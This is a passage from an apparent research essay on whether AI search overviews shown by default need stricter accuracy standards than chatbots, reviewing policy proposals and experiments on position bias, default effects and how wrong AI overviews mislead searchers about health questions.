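A false statement is just as false in a chat window as at the top of a results page. Supporters of a uniform standard argue that a company that knows how to make an answer more accurate has no excuse for giving app users a less accurate one.

Wachter and colleagues make the most developed case for a duty of this breadth, although they don't discuss placement as such. They are concerned with "careless speech", which is plausible, confident text that contains small errors, misleading references or biased information. Each instance may do little damage, but they expect the damage to science, education and public debate to build up over years. They found few duties to tell the truth in European law, and those mostly bind particular professions or public bodies. They therefore propose a new duty for companies that provide general or single-purpose language models,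 and for the commercial products derived from them. They argue that the duty must be broad because a narrow one would miss harm spread across many small instances.

The duty governs how companies work and sets no maximum error rate. They would have to align their models with reliable knowledge, draw on a wide range of sources, report publicly on how they do this, and involve the public in contentious subjects.

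However, equally false answers aren't necessarily equally harmful. People expect more care from the leaflet in a box of pills than from a remark at a dinner party, even if both contain the same mistake about the dose. A reliability standard limits risk, which depends on who reads the answer and what they do next. The careless speech argument is stronger because it assumes only that errors do some harm in every placement, and it allows for a stricter rule in some of them. Here too, an experiment could measure whether the same error has the same effect in both places.

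### The subject may matter more than the place

A rule based only on placement would be stricter about an overview that gives the wrong year for a film than about a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a heart drug. The main appeal of basing the standard on stakes is that it avoids this result, which hardly anyone would defend.

Google accepts that some topics require more reliability than others. Its guidelines for judging search results set a higher standard for pages on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health, finance and safety, and PPC Land reports that Google wants more precision on these topics than on entertainment. Van Kolfschooten and Gross doubt that the policy extends to AI Overviews, and Common Sense Media concludes from its tests that the overviews do not meet this standard.

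A stakes-based standard works only if software can identify what is at stake, and a search often contains little information about that. One of Common Sense Media's testers wrote that they wouldn't need their email account after they were gone and asked how their mother could get into it. The overview explained how to set up access for a relative but missed the sign of suicidal intent. In another test, someone who had searched for extreme weight loss asked about a red mark on their knuckles. The overview suggested skin conditions, while AI Mode, which uses what the person typed earlier in the session, identified the mark as a possible sign of purging and urged emergency care.

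These cases make it harder to separate stakes from placement. A conversation gives a system more evidence of how serious a question is than a search does, so a company may need wider safety margins for overviews simply because it can't identify high-stakes searches as well. Auditors could check this by measuring how often each product recognizes a high-stakes question.

### Chatbots may need the stricter standard

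If people rely more on chatbots and see fewer alternatives there, chatbots should have to be more accurate. Aral and colleagues cite two randomized experiments in which people using AI search tools finished faster and did about as well as with ordinary search when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. They also cite experiments in which people sought a narrower range of views when a language model answered them.

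Both findings compare AI search with a traditional list of links. They don't show that a chatbot misleads people more than an overview does, because an overview is also an AI answer. The figures in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How Google's "Near-Accurate" AI Overviews Fuels Misinformation* don't show this either. The article mentions one report in which only 8% of people consistently cross-checked AI output and another in which people followed wrong AI guidance nearly 80% of the time.

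Chatbot users are also selective about what they believe. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) looked at cases where a chatbot's first answer was correct. People who trusted chatbots, or knew the subject, were more likely to agree with it. People who thought the question would be hard for a chatbot were often wrong about what it could do, and they tended to reject the correct answer, so distrust can lead to mistakes too.

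The two kinds of product may also attract different questions. Reid told Search Engine Land that people are more likely to bring factual questions to Search or AI Mode and creative ones to the Gemini app. That would weaken the case for a stricter factual standard in Google's chatbot, but it is little evidence about how people use ChatGPT or Claude. This argument depends on comparing the same answers to the same questions in the two settings.

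### Withholding answers and telling the placements apart

Any stricter standard means fewer answers, and people are worse off when they lose a useful one. Reid thinks it is "better to help them get started" even if Google can't take them all the way. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times* similarly argues that, because websites also contain errors, overviews should be judged by whether people are better informed with them than without them, not by error rates alone.

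Common Sense Media found some cases where withholding an AI answer served users badly. When a tester told AI Mode that they felt like a burden to their family, it returned only links, two of them to forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. Testers who said that someone had made or shared intimate images of them often got only links from AI Overview. These cases don't show that Google should have let the AI answer, since it could instead have shown a fixed box with verified help lines, as Common Sense Media would prefer. A better fallback of this kind makes a strict threshold much less harmful.

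Another practical objection is that default exposure has no clear boundary. PPC Land's *Google's Liz Reid on why search won't die when AI answers everything* describes how Google began letting people move directly from an overview into an AI Mode conversation in January 2026. Attaching a photo to an ordinary search opens AI Mode automatically. Overviews have also started to sound like chatbots. Mehta (2026) reports in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* that someone who searched for "you mean a lot to me" felt that the overview was flirting with them.

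A rule could still depend on what the person did just before the answer appeared. By attaching the photo, the person chose to search with a picture, and AI Mode came with that search by default.

### Who decides what is accurate?

A government that sets an accuracy standard has to decide, or appoint someone to decide, which answers are true. Officials could then press companies to treat criticism of the government as error. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher at Mozilla, argued in 2024 that people can't always agree on what is true, so it makes little sense to expect machines to.

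Aral and colleagues describe a possible example of political influence. Google showed AI overviews for 1% of Covid searches in 2024 and 66% in 2025. The researchers link the increase to an order Donald Trump issued on the first day of his second term, which ended federal efforts against online misinformation, and they write that exposure jumped "almost overnight". Their data can't establish the timing or the cause, because the last searches of 2024 and the first of 2025 were more than nine months apart, and overviews became more common on nearly every subject in between. Still, Google changed what billions of people could see about Covid without announcing it, and politics is a plausible reason.

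The objection is strongest against official rulings on disputed facts, and weaker against rules about whether an answer matches its own sources or what companies must disclose. Aral and colleagues propose audited reports that include rates of unsupported claims, without requiring a minimum level of accuracy. Wachter and colleagues say that no single body, public or private, should be the "sole arbiter of truth", so the duty they propose concerns methods. Their legal analysis covers only Europe, and American constitutional law protects much false speech. A standard that Google sets for itself is not government censorship, but it leaves the decision to a private company.

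An official standard that covered only default answers would not apply to chatbots or ordinary links, so people could still find views that the standard excluded. This partly supports making the required reliability depend on placement. But the top of the results page is where a government would most want influence.

### Stakes first, then placement

Under a combined view, the stakes of the question set the base standard, and answers that people see by default must meet a stricter one. Common Sense Media's ratings come close to this. The organization scores each harm by severity and likelihood, and attributes Google's lowest rating to "severe consequence, recurring likelihood, no ability to opt out". It had earlier rated three versions of the Gemini chatbot one step better, partly because parents and schools can block them and partly because they have safeguards that Search lacks.

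Two other ratings from Common Sense Media suggest that choice matters little when the stakes are high enough. It gave AI Mode the same lowest rating as AI Overview, although people usually have to click to reach AI Mode. It also gave Gemini that rating for mental health support, although people choose to open Gemini.

The table applies the combined view with invented numbers, halving the errors a company may make when the answer appears by default.

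| Question | Wrong answers allowed per 1,000, chatbot | Wrong answers allowed per 1,000, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Year of a film | 100 | 50 |
| Tax deadline | 20 | 10 |
| Dose of a heart drug | 2 | 1 |

A chatbot's answer about a drug dose now rightly has a far stricter limit than an answer about a film above the search results. But halving the limit for overviews needs its own justification. If a company has already allowed for how many errors readers catch in each place and how good the links are, it can't cite those facts again as a reason for it. The main remaining reason is that overviews are harder to avoid, along with any stronger promises the company makes about them. If experiments show that chatbot users catch fewer errors, correcting for that could outweigh the halving and leave chatbots with the stricter limit.

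Enforcement gets harder as the stakes rise. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 5% one, at the usual level of statistical significance, needs about 430 answers from each placement. Distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 from each, and someone qualified has to check every answer. For drug doses, it would be far easier to verify that Google offers an off switch or shows a health service page instead of an AI answer.

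## Experiments on search rank and default settings before AI answers

An off switch for AI Overviews and the links under an overview protect only the people who use them. Long before AI answers existed, researchers ran experiments on two tendencies that affect whether people do. Position bias is the tendency to look at, click and trust an item because it is ranked high. The default effect is the tendency to stay with whatever option applies when one does nothing.

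### Separating rank from quality

The top result on a search page gets the most clicks, but search engines are designed to put the best result there, so people may be choosing it on its merits. To separate the effect of rank from that of quality, researchers change the order of the results without telling the searchers. They also ask other people, who see the results in random order, to judge how relevant each one is. If searchers care only about quality, a page's share of clicks should not depend on its position, whereas if they care only about rank, the top position should get the same share whatever page is there.

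For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. In the first phase, which produced usable eye data from 29 students, the students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the top one far more.

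For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students and altered Google's pages before they reached the screen. Of the 16 with usable eye data, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse. Nobody suspected anything. Adding up the clicks of the normal and swapped groups gives this table:

| Result that the judges found more relevant | Pages shown | Clicked only the top result | Clicked only the second |
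|---|---|---|---|
| The top one | 64 | 34 | 2 |
| The second one | 56 | 15 | 9 |
| Neither | 79 | 20 | 4 |

The better result got 34 of the 36 single clicks when it was on top, but only 9 of 24 when it was second. Quality clearly mattered too, since the top result lost much of its lead when the one below it was better. In a longer account of the experiment, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, in each group separately. Their test treats every search as independent, though each student made many, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests.

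Reversing the order of the results moved the average position of a clicked result from 2.66 to 4.03. If the students had kept clicking the same pages regardless of order, it would have moved to about 8.3 on a page of ten results, so the actual shift was roughly a quarter as large. The students also clicked less often when the order was reversed.

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues also concluded in *In Google we trust* (2007) that students favored higher positions even when the text there was less relevant. Their paper shouldn't count as separate confirmation, because the team and the three conditions were largely the same.

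*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008) provides better confirmation. In this Dublin study, 30 science students answered computer science questions, such as who invented the programming language Java, using a copy of Google that showed some lists in normal order and others in reverse. The table shows how often their first click went to the result that Google ranked first and the one it ranked tenth.

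| | Shown at the top | Shown at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first result | 70% | 10% |
| Google's tenth result | 41% | 2% |

Position mattered more than quality here. The best result lost 60 percentage points when it was moved to the bottom, while the top position lost only 29 when it held the worst result. Another 14 students ranked shuffled lists by hand, and their rankings largely matched Google's, so the searchers could probably have recognized the better pages if they had looked.

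*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018), a German replication, found searchers less dependent on rank. It tested 25 students with the same three orders. The best result got about 80% of first clicks when it was ranked first, 55% when second and 50% when last. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had far more influence on what they clicked.

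At the bottom of the page, the best result kept half the clicks in Hamburg but only a tenth in Dublin. Many of the German students were studying library science, which may have made them unusually careful. The tasks also differed. Half of the German ones asked for a particular page, such as a zoo's homepage, so only one result was correct. A student who wants to know who invented Java can stop at the first result that seems to give the answer. If the difference in tasks explains the gap, position bias should be strongest for plain factual questions, which are also the questions that AI answers are best suited to.

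A search result's rank affects both what people click and whether they find what they need. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) placed the right result at different positions on the page. When it was lower on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often.

### The click model

The simplest model of position bias assumes that a person clicks a result only if they examine it and then judge it relevant. The chance of examining it depends on its position, and the chance of judging it relevant depends on the page:

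**chance of a click = chance of examining × chance of judging relevant**

Suppose people examine the top result in 90% of searches and the fifth result in 30%. Page A seems relevant to 40% of the people who examine it, and page B to 80%.

| | Top position | Fifth position |
|---|---|---|
| Page A | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Page B | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

If A is at the top and B is fifth, A gets 36 clicks per hundred searches and B gets 24, although B is twice as good. Swapping them shows that A's lead came from its position, because each page gets three times as many clicks at the top as in fifth place. The two examination rates (0.9 and 0.3) have the same ratio. A search company can therefore estimate how much attention users give each position by moving pages around, without tracking their eyes.

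The model doesn't fit the Cornell results well. The students looked at the top two results about equally often, so two equally relevant pages should have got about the same number of clicks. Instead, in 20 cases the students clicked only the top one, and in 4 cases only the second. Joachims and colleagues concluded in 2005 that people trust the search engine's ranking and so judge the top result more favorably, but in 2007 they offered this only as a conjecture.

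Keane and colleagues thought it more likely that people "satisfice", or stop at the first result that seems good enough. Two of the researchers had earlier found the same bias with plain text lists that didn't look like a search engine. The Cornell data also fit this explanation, because when students in the first phase clicked the top result, they had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time.

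The difference between attention and trust matters for the confidence threshold. If a placement only makes more people examine an answer, right and wrong answers gain readers in the same proportion, so the ratio of people who act on wrong answers to people who act on right ones stays the same. If the placement also makes people less critical, that ratio rises.

For example, suppose that people who examine an answer act on 80% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones. When the answer is at the top of the page, they trust it more and reject half as many right and wrong answers, so they act on 90% and 70%. Suppose also that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and that people who don't act on the answer get half as much benefit from the links as they would from a right answer. The threshold then rises from 0.905 to 0.937, so the company should tolerate an error rate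 of 6.3% instead of 9.5%. If the top position only led more people to examine the answer, the threshold would stay at 0.905.

Little evidence shows that rank alone creates this kind of trust. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) notes that earlier studies of rank and clicks had not directly tested whether people click higher results because they trust them more. In its three online experiments on Covid-19 searches, the 3,196 participants clicked higher results more often but didn't rate them as more trustworthy.

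### Search order and political opinions

People can click a page without believing it, so other experiments have measured their opinions before and after a search. The best known are five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters, which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015).

Most participants were Americans who read about two candidates in an Australian election, which was chosen because they would know little about either candidate. They said whom they would vote for, searched on an imitation of Google, and then answered again. Everyone could open the same pages, but pages favoring one candidate ranked highest for one group, and pages favoring the opponent ranked highest for another. Because only the order differed, a difference in opinion between the groups had to come from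 the ranking.

Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. In the summary of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) later put the shift at up to 80% in some demographic groups.

These percentages are the number of extra people who would vote for the favored candidate after searching, divided by the number who would have done so before. If 50 people out of 100 support a candidate at first and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20%, though only 10 people in 100 have changed sides. The effect was much weaker among Indian voters during a real election campaign in 2014.

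Epstein and Ji Li published a replication in 2024, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, with 1,137 people in the United States. It covered topics other than elections, including artificial intelligence and fracking. Opinions again moved in the direction of the biased results, though the replication came from the same research group and used much the same method.

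### Answer boxes and voice assistants

Since 2014, Google has shown direct answers, known as featured snippets, in a box above its ordinary results. A featured snippet usually quotes a single web page, whereas an AI Overview is new text based on several. Featured snippets are the closest precedent for AI Overviews because they are equally prominent and also appear without the user asking for them.

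Epstein and colleagues tested their own version of these boxes in the 2022 paper, which covers 1,736 people in three experiments. The boxes were blunt, and one began with the words "Julia Gillard is the better candidate."

In the first experiment, 421 people saw search results that favored one candidate, with or without a box that favored the same candidate. The shift toward that candidate was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who saw the box clicked fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25.

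The second experiment put the box above balanced results, which alternated between the candidates. Among the 119 people who saw a box, the shift was 38.6%. If half had supported the favored candidate at the start, about 69% would have at the end. On an 11-point scale of voting preference, the average moved by less than one point. Ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness did not reliably shift toward the candidate the box favored, so people may have learned from the box which answer to give without changing their view of the candidates.

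The size of the shift is uncertain because the groups were small. In the comparison group of 58 people who saw no box, support for Gillard rose from 41% to 52%, even though the search results they saw were balanced. That change could have been due to chance. Because some people saw the box for one candidate and others saw it for the other candidate, most of any general drift toward Gillard should have cancelled out.

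In the third experiment, 1,138 people asked questions of an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, and heard its answers. Epstein and colleagues report that a single biased answer shifted votes by more than 40% and that several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%.

A spoken answer, like a chatbot's reply, comes without a list of competing results. In the voice experiment, one such answer moved votes about as much as one box above balanced links. If that comparison is sound, the links did little to reduce the answer's influence. But the experiments used different candidates, wording and people, so the similar figures may be a coincidence. A proper test would randomly assign people to get the same wrong answer with or without links.

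People who noticed the bias reacted differently depending on the search results below the box. When the box agreed with biased results, those who reported bias moved further toward the favored candidate than those who didn't. When the box stood above balanced results, they moved much less (12.5% compared with 44.4%). Balanced links may have helped the more suspicious readers, but few people were in this group, and people who notice bias probably differ from the rest in other ways.

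### Featured snippets about health

The best evidence from outside Epstein's group comes from researchers at the University of Regensburg and their colleagues. In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) asked 96 people in Britain whether four medical treatments work, such as melatonin for jet lag. They took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarize medical research. Each person answered before and after seeing a page of search results, and saw a different kind of page for each treatment.

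| What the page showed | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results only | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| A correct snippet on top | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| A wrong snippet on top | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| A snippet that contradicted the person's first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |

A single wrong snippet halved the share of correct answers, even though the other nine results included both right and wrong answers. People also became more confident after seeing each kind of page, including the one with the wrong snippet.

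The paper overstates its statistical certainty. With 96 people, its test for changed answers can't produce a statistic above 96, but the paper reports 226 for the wrong snippet. The published numbers fit exactly if the calculation counted every answer ten times, perhaps because each person also rated ten search results. When each person is counted once, 33 people changed from a right answer to a wrong one after the wrong snippet and only 4 changed the other way, which is still far beyond chance. After the correct snippet, 24 people changed to the right answer and 10 to the wrong one, which is weaker evidence of a benefit. The small falls in correct answers after ordinary results and after contradicting snippets could easily be due to chance.

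The experiment probably exaggerates how gullible people are in ordinary life. The researchers chose treatments that most people were unsure about. Participants couldn't open any of the pages and had no personal reason to care about the answer. Someone with back pain who is deciding whether to pay for traction might read further. But the participants had to rate the credibility of all ten results, so they probably gave the rest of the page more attention than most searchers would.

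Bink and colleagues conclude that a search engine should show a featured snippet only when it can be confident that the answer is correct, which amounts to a high confidence threshold for answers at the top of the page. Their experiment supports caution about such answers, but it has no chatbot condition, so it doesn't show whether the threshold for a chatbot should be lower.

### Featured snippets about debated questions

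In a second experiment, *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (2023), Bink, Schwarz and colleagues used questions without a correct answer, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The 182 participants had no strong opinion beforehand. This time they could open the pages, but only 17.6% clicked on anything, and about half of the clicks went to the page the snippet came from.

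On a seven-point scale, people who saw a snippet in favor moved 0.55 points toward agreement, and people who saw one against moved 0.28 points toward disagreement. A gap of 0.83 points is fairly large for one short search, but most people stayed close to where they began. Some adopted the snippet's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Of the 99 people who hadn't already used its type of argument, 32% used it afterwards. The researchers had expected 14% by chance because they sorted arguments into seven types. That baseline is doubtful, since some types come to mind much more easily than others.

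This experiment can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of being first, because every results page had a boxed snippet at the top. Four webpages with strong opinions always took the top four places, and only the first had a box around it. A first result without a box might have had much the same effect.

Some of the influence may have been reasonable, because a good argument can be a sound reason to change one's mind. Participants wrote about arguments that were new to them, and one had never considered how patents affect the price of insulin. The medical experiment is better evidence for a reliability standard, because it shows people moving from a right answer to a wrong one.

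The two research groups agree that a prominent answer can change what people say they believe, at least if they had no firm view before. The very large effects on votes and the evidence about voice assistants come mainly from Epstein's group. Both groups used artificial searches and asked for opinions within minutes, so their experiments can't show how long a false belief lasts or how often people would act on it. Snippets also differ from AI answers in length and style, so experiments that vary AI summaries are a better guide to how AI answers affect people.

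### Why people keep defaults

Defaults raise a different problem from rank. If people could turn AI Overviews off for good, would those who dislike or distrust them do it? Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with a default:

- *Effort.* Keeping the default takes no work, while changing it means finding a setting and making a decision.
- *Implied endorsement.* People may take the default as advice from whoever set it. A searcher might suppose that Google wouldn't put AI answers at the top unless they were good.
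- *A changed reference point.* People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and they come to treat the default as something they already have. Once overviews are a normal part of search, turning them off feels like giving something up.

*Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 2003) reports a well-known experiment on defaults. It asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% of them agreed. This is close to the opt-out result, so in this case the opt-in default kept many people from what they would otherwise have chosen.

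Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. About 12% of Germans had consented to donation under an opt-in system, compared with more than 99% of Austrians under an opt-out one. Actual donations differed much less. After allowing for other differences between countries, they estimated that opt-out raised the donation rate by about 16%. A person who has never heard of the register counts as consenting in Austria, but a donation still depends on hospitals and often on the family.

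### How large default effects are

In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson combined 58 experiments on defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, making an option the default would raise the share of people who end up with it from 50% to roughly 75%.

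The effects of defaults varied widely across the 58 studies. They were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when people took the default as a recommendation or compared other options against it. AI Overviews could plausibly work in both of these ways, though none of the studies tested them.

An average like this may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often than studies that find nothing. In 2022, researchers argued over this problem in research on nudges, changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Nudges include defaults, reminders and simpler labels.

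Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022) and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They saw signs of publication bias but thought that nudges worked on the whole. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with statistical models that estimate how many weak results are missing. The average fell to 0.04, practically zero.

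The finding by Maier and colleagues is less damaging to defaults than their title suggests. The corrected evidence was inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults, whereas it pointed toward no average effect for information and reminders. Effects also still differed greatly between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average is near zero. The corrections depend on assumptions about which studies go unpublished. The safest conclusion is that 0.68 is probably too high for a typical default, and that a large experiment on search engines is a better guide to search than an average across studies of organ donation, pensions and electricity contracts.

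### An experiment with default search engines

Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran such an experiment with 2,354 people who used the web on desktop computers, and reported it in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). They wanted to know why so many people use Google instead of Microsoft's Bing, and tried several changes on people who were using Google:

- Some had to make an active choice between search engines. This raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points.
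- Some had their default changed from Google to Bing. Many never switched back, though they could have done so.
- Some accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks. They came to think better of it, and 33% chose to keep it afterwards.

When Google users were asked to choose a search engine, nearly all of them picked Google again, which suggests that the effort of switching isn't what keeps most people on Google. But many of the people whose default was changed to Bing kept using it. Allcott and colleagues attribute this to persistent inattention, meaning that people don't think about their search engine unless something prompts them.

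A permanent off switch for AI Overviews might work similarly. If it were in a settings menu, most people would probably never use it, including some who would turn overviews off if asked. This supports critics who say that an off switch isn't enough and that default answers should be more accurate. If Google instead asked everyone once whether they wanted AI answers, the result might show how many people object. We can't predict that result from the Bing experiment, because people who prefer Google to Bing may feel differently about a feature within Google.

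A third of the people who were paid to try Bing wanted to keep it, so many had apparently underestimated it. Some people who say they don't want AI answers might also change their minds after using them. But people can judge whether a search engine is pleasant to use more easily than whether an answer about a drug is correct, so their satisfaction after two weeks would be poor evidence of accuracy.

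Default experiments also can't show whether people believe what they see. A default largely determines how many people are shown an AI answer, but not how many of them act on a wrong one. Someone may leave AI Overviews on and scroll past them every time, while someone else may turn them off and believe whatever a chatbot tells them.

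## Experiments with AI answers in search pages and chatbots

### Moving a summary down the page

To test whether placement affects how much people believe an AI answer, researchers have to move the answer without changing its words. Yiwei Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,004 American adults in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (This is not the Xu who counted unsupported claims in overviews.) Each participant looked at an imitation results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order.

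The comparison group saw only those results. For the other four groups, the researchers added a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the headlines and snippets of the twelve results, so the comparison group could read the same information.

Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how many points the average answer moved toward the summary's point of view. Asterisks mark statistically significant shifts.

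| | Summary compared with none | Top compared with middle |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, summary of benefits | 0.38* | 0.15 |
| Attitude, summary of harms | 0.40* | 0.26* |
| Intended behavior, summary of benefits | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Intended behavior, summary of harms | 0.35* | 0.17 |
| Policy support, summary of benefits | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Policy support, summary of harms | 0.34* | 0.10 |

The attitude shifts in the left-hand column are about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to roughly the 60th percentile. Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries affected all three outcomes because they tested the two kinds of summary together. When the two kinds are considered separately, only summaries of harms reliably changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

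The paper also reports the effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains after setting other factors aside. For attitudes, the presence of a summary explained 5.2% of the variation and its position explained only 0.4%, so most of the variation had other sources.

These percentages may understate the importance of position, because eta squared grows with the square of a shift. The results imply that a summary at the top moved attitudes by about 0.45 to 0.53 points, and one in the middle by about 0.27 to 0.30. Summaries may therefore have been one and a half to two times as persuasive at the top as in the middle. But the estimates are imprecise, and the top position's advantage was significant only for attitudes.

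Participants who saw the summary at the top didn't trust it more or find it more useful than those who saw it in the middle. This suggests that the top position worked by attracting attention, which would not by itself justify a higher confidence threshold.

The experiment can't show whether people catch more errors in one position than in the other, because it didn't compare accurate summaries with inaccurate ones. The links didn't work, so participants couldn't use them to check the summaries. Participants also had no reason of their own to search.

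### Clicks in everyday searches

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied people's own searches instead. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop, and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in early 2026. Google looked as usual for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of both groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

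When Google produced an overview, people who could see it clicked on unpaid links to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension had hidden it. When Google didn't produce one, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

The April draft reported a 38% fall, from 0.61 to 0.38. A June revision put the fall at 39.8%. According to PPC Land, the revision used 68,089 searches instead of 70,132, and the averages changed to 0.62 and 0.37. The groups had the same number of people in both versions, so the higher percentage comes from a small change in the data rather than a new experiment.

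According to Liu's *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), a second randomized experiment also found about 40% fewer clicks. Stephanie Wang and colleagues reported that experiment in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (2026). The two experiments agree so closely that there is little doubt overviews reduce clicks.

Nearly all the lost clicks came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, which made up more than 80% of searches with an overview. In those searches, showing the overview cut clicks by 47%, from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower on the page had no effect. The difference may not be due only to position, because Google chooses where the overview appears, as Agarwal and Sen point out. Google may put overviews lower when people want a particular website, which they would click on anyway. The experiment by Xu and colleagues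 is better evidence about the effect of position because it assigned position at random, though it measured opinions instead of clicks.

Many people just want a quick fact that the overview gets right, so a lost click isn't always a missed chance to catch an error. But the visits that overviews prevented don't seem to have been trivial. PPC Land reports that people whose overviews were hidden stayed on the websites they visited for about as long as people who could see overviews, and were no more likely to leave at once. People also don't make much use of the links inside overviews, which Agarwal and Sen say accounted for about 8% of all clicks.

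Overviews reduced clicks by about 0.28 per search among people who were comfortable with AI tools and by 0.15 among the rest. They also reduced clicks more among people over 37 than among younger people. The smaller drop among people less comfortable with AI is the opposite of what one might expect if inexperienced users depend most on overviews.

### Whether people miss the overviews

At the end of the two weeks, the groups with and without overviews both rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding things at 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5.

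This finding is evidence about *v*, the value of the fallback in the threshold calculation. If people lose little when an overview is missing, Google can withhold doubtful ones, and the threshold for the results page should be high. The finding supports the thesis more than the loss of clicks does, because fewer clicks could mean that people had found what they wanted.

This evidence is far from conclusive, though. Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, and more than half of all searches had no overview in either group, so a modest benefit on the rest might not show up in an overall rating. People who hadn't noticed that the overviews were missing also had no reason to rate Google lower.

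People who get an AI answer may still read its sources. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment at The Washington Post that compared ordinary searches of the newspaper's archive with searches that also returned an AI answer at the top. Among 37,561 readers, the AI answer lowered the share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result by 21 percentage points, but raised the share that led to a click on an article cited in the answer by 14 points. Readers shown AI answers also searched more often, so they opened 6% more articles overall. These readers were more willing to open sources than Google users are, perhaps because the sources all came from a newspaper they had already chosen to visit. The experiment didn't test whether the answers were accurate.

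### A wrong overview about health

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an AI overview is wrong in *Can You Tell Me?*. They asked 261 people one question each: whether antioxidants help women who have trouble conceiving, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with lower back pain. Participants typed their own searches and could open real websites. One group saw ordinary links, and another saw an AI overview above them. If someone in the second group searched for the answer directly, the software prompted the model to give the wrong answer.

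| | Ordinary links | Links below a wrong overview |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 81 |
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% |

The overview reduced the share of correct answers by about 23 percentage points without lowering people's confidence. More than a third of them opened none of the links to better information directly below it.

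People who opened at least one result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% of those who opened none. These figures also include a third group, which had the wrong overview and a chat assistant. People with ordinary links were more likely both to open results and to be right, so some of the difference comes from combining the groups. If opening a result made no difference within any group, combining them would still produce a gap of about 4 percentage points, out of the 22 observed. Reading the results may explain much of the rest, but people who open results probably also think harder about the question.

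The links were an imperfect safeguard anyway, because people preferred good news. Bink and colleagues looked at the first result that people clicked after each search. When its snippet gave a clear yes or no, the answer was yes 97% of the time, although about a third of the snippets with a clear answer had a no. The correct answer was no for antioxidants and traction.

No participants saw a correct overview, so the experiment measures only the damage from errors. An earlier experiment by Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler tested both correct and incorrect featured snippets. Compared with ordinary results, a correct snippet raised the share of right answers by about 9 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 33. At those rates, snippets would have to be right at least 78% of the time to leave people better informed on average. This estimate is rough, because the gain from a correct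 snippet could be due to chance. It also counts all mistakes as equally bad, so the threshold would be higher for treatments that can harm people.

### When people check a chatbot

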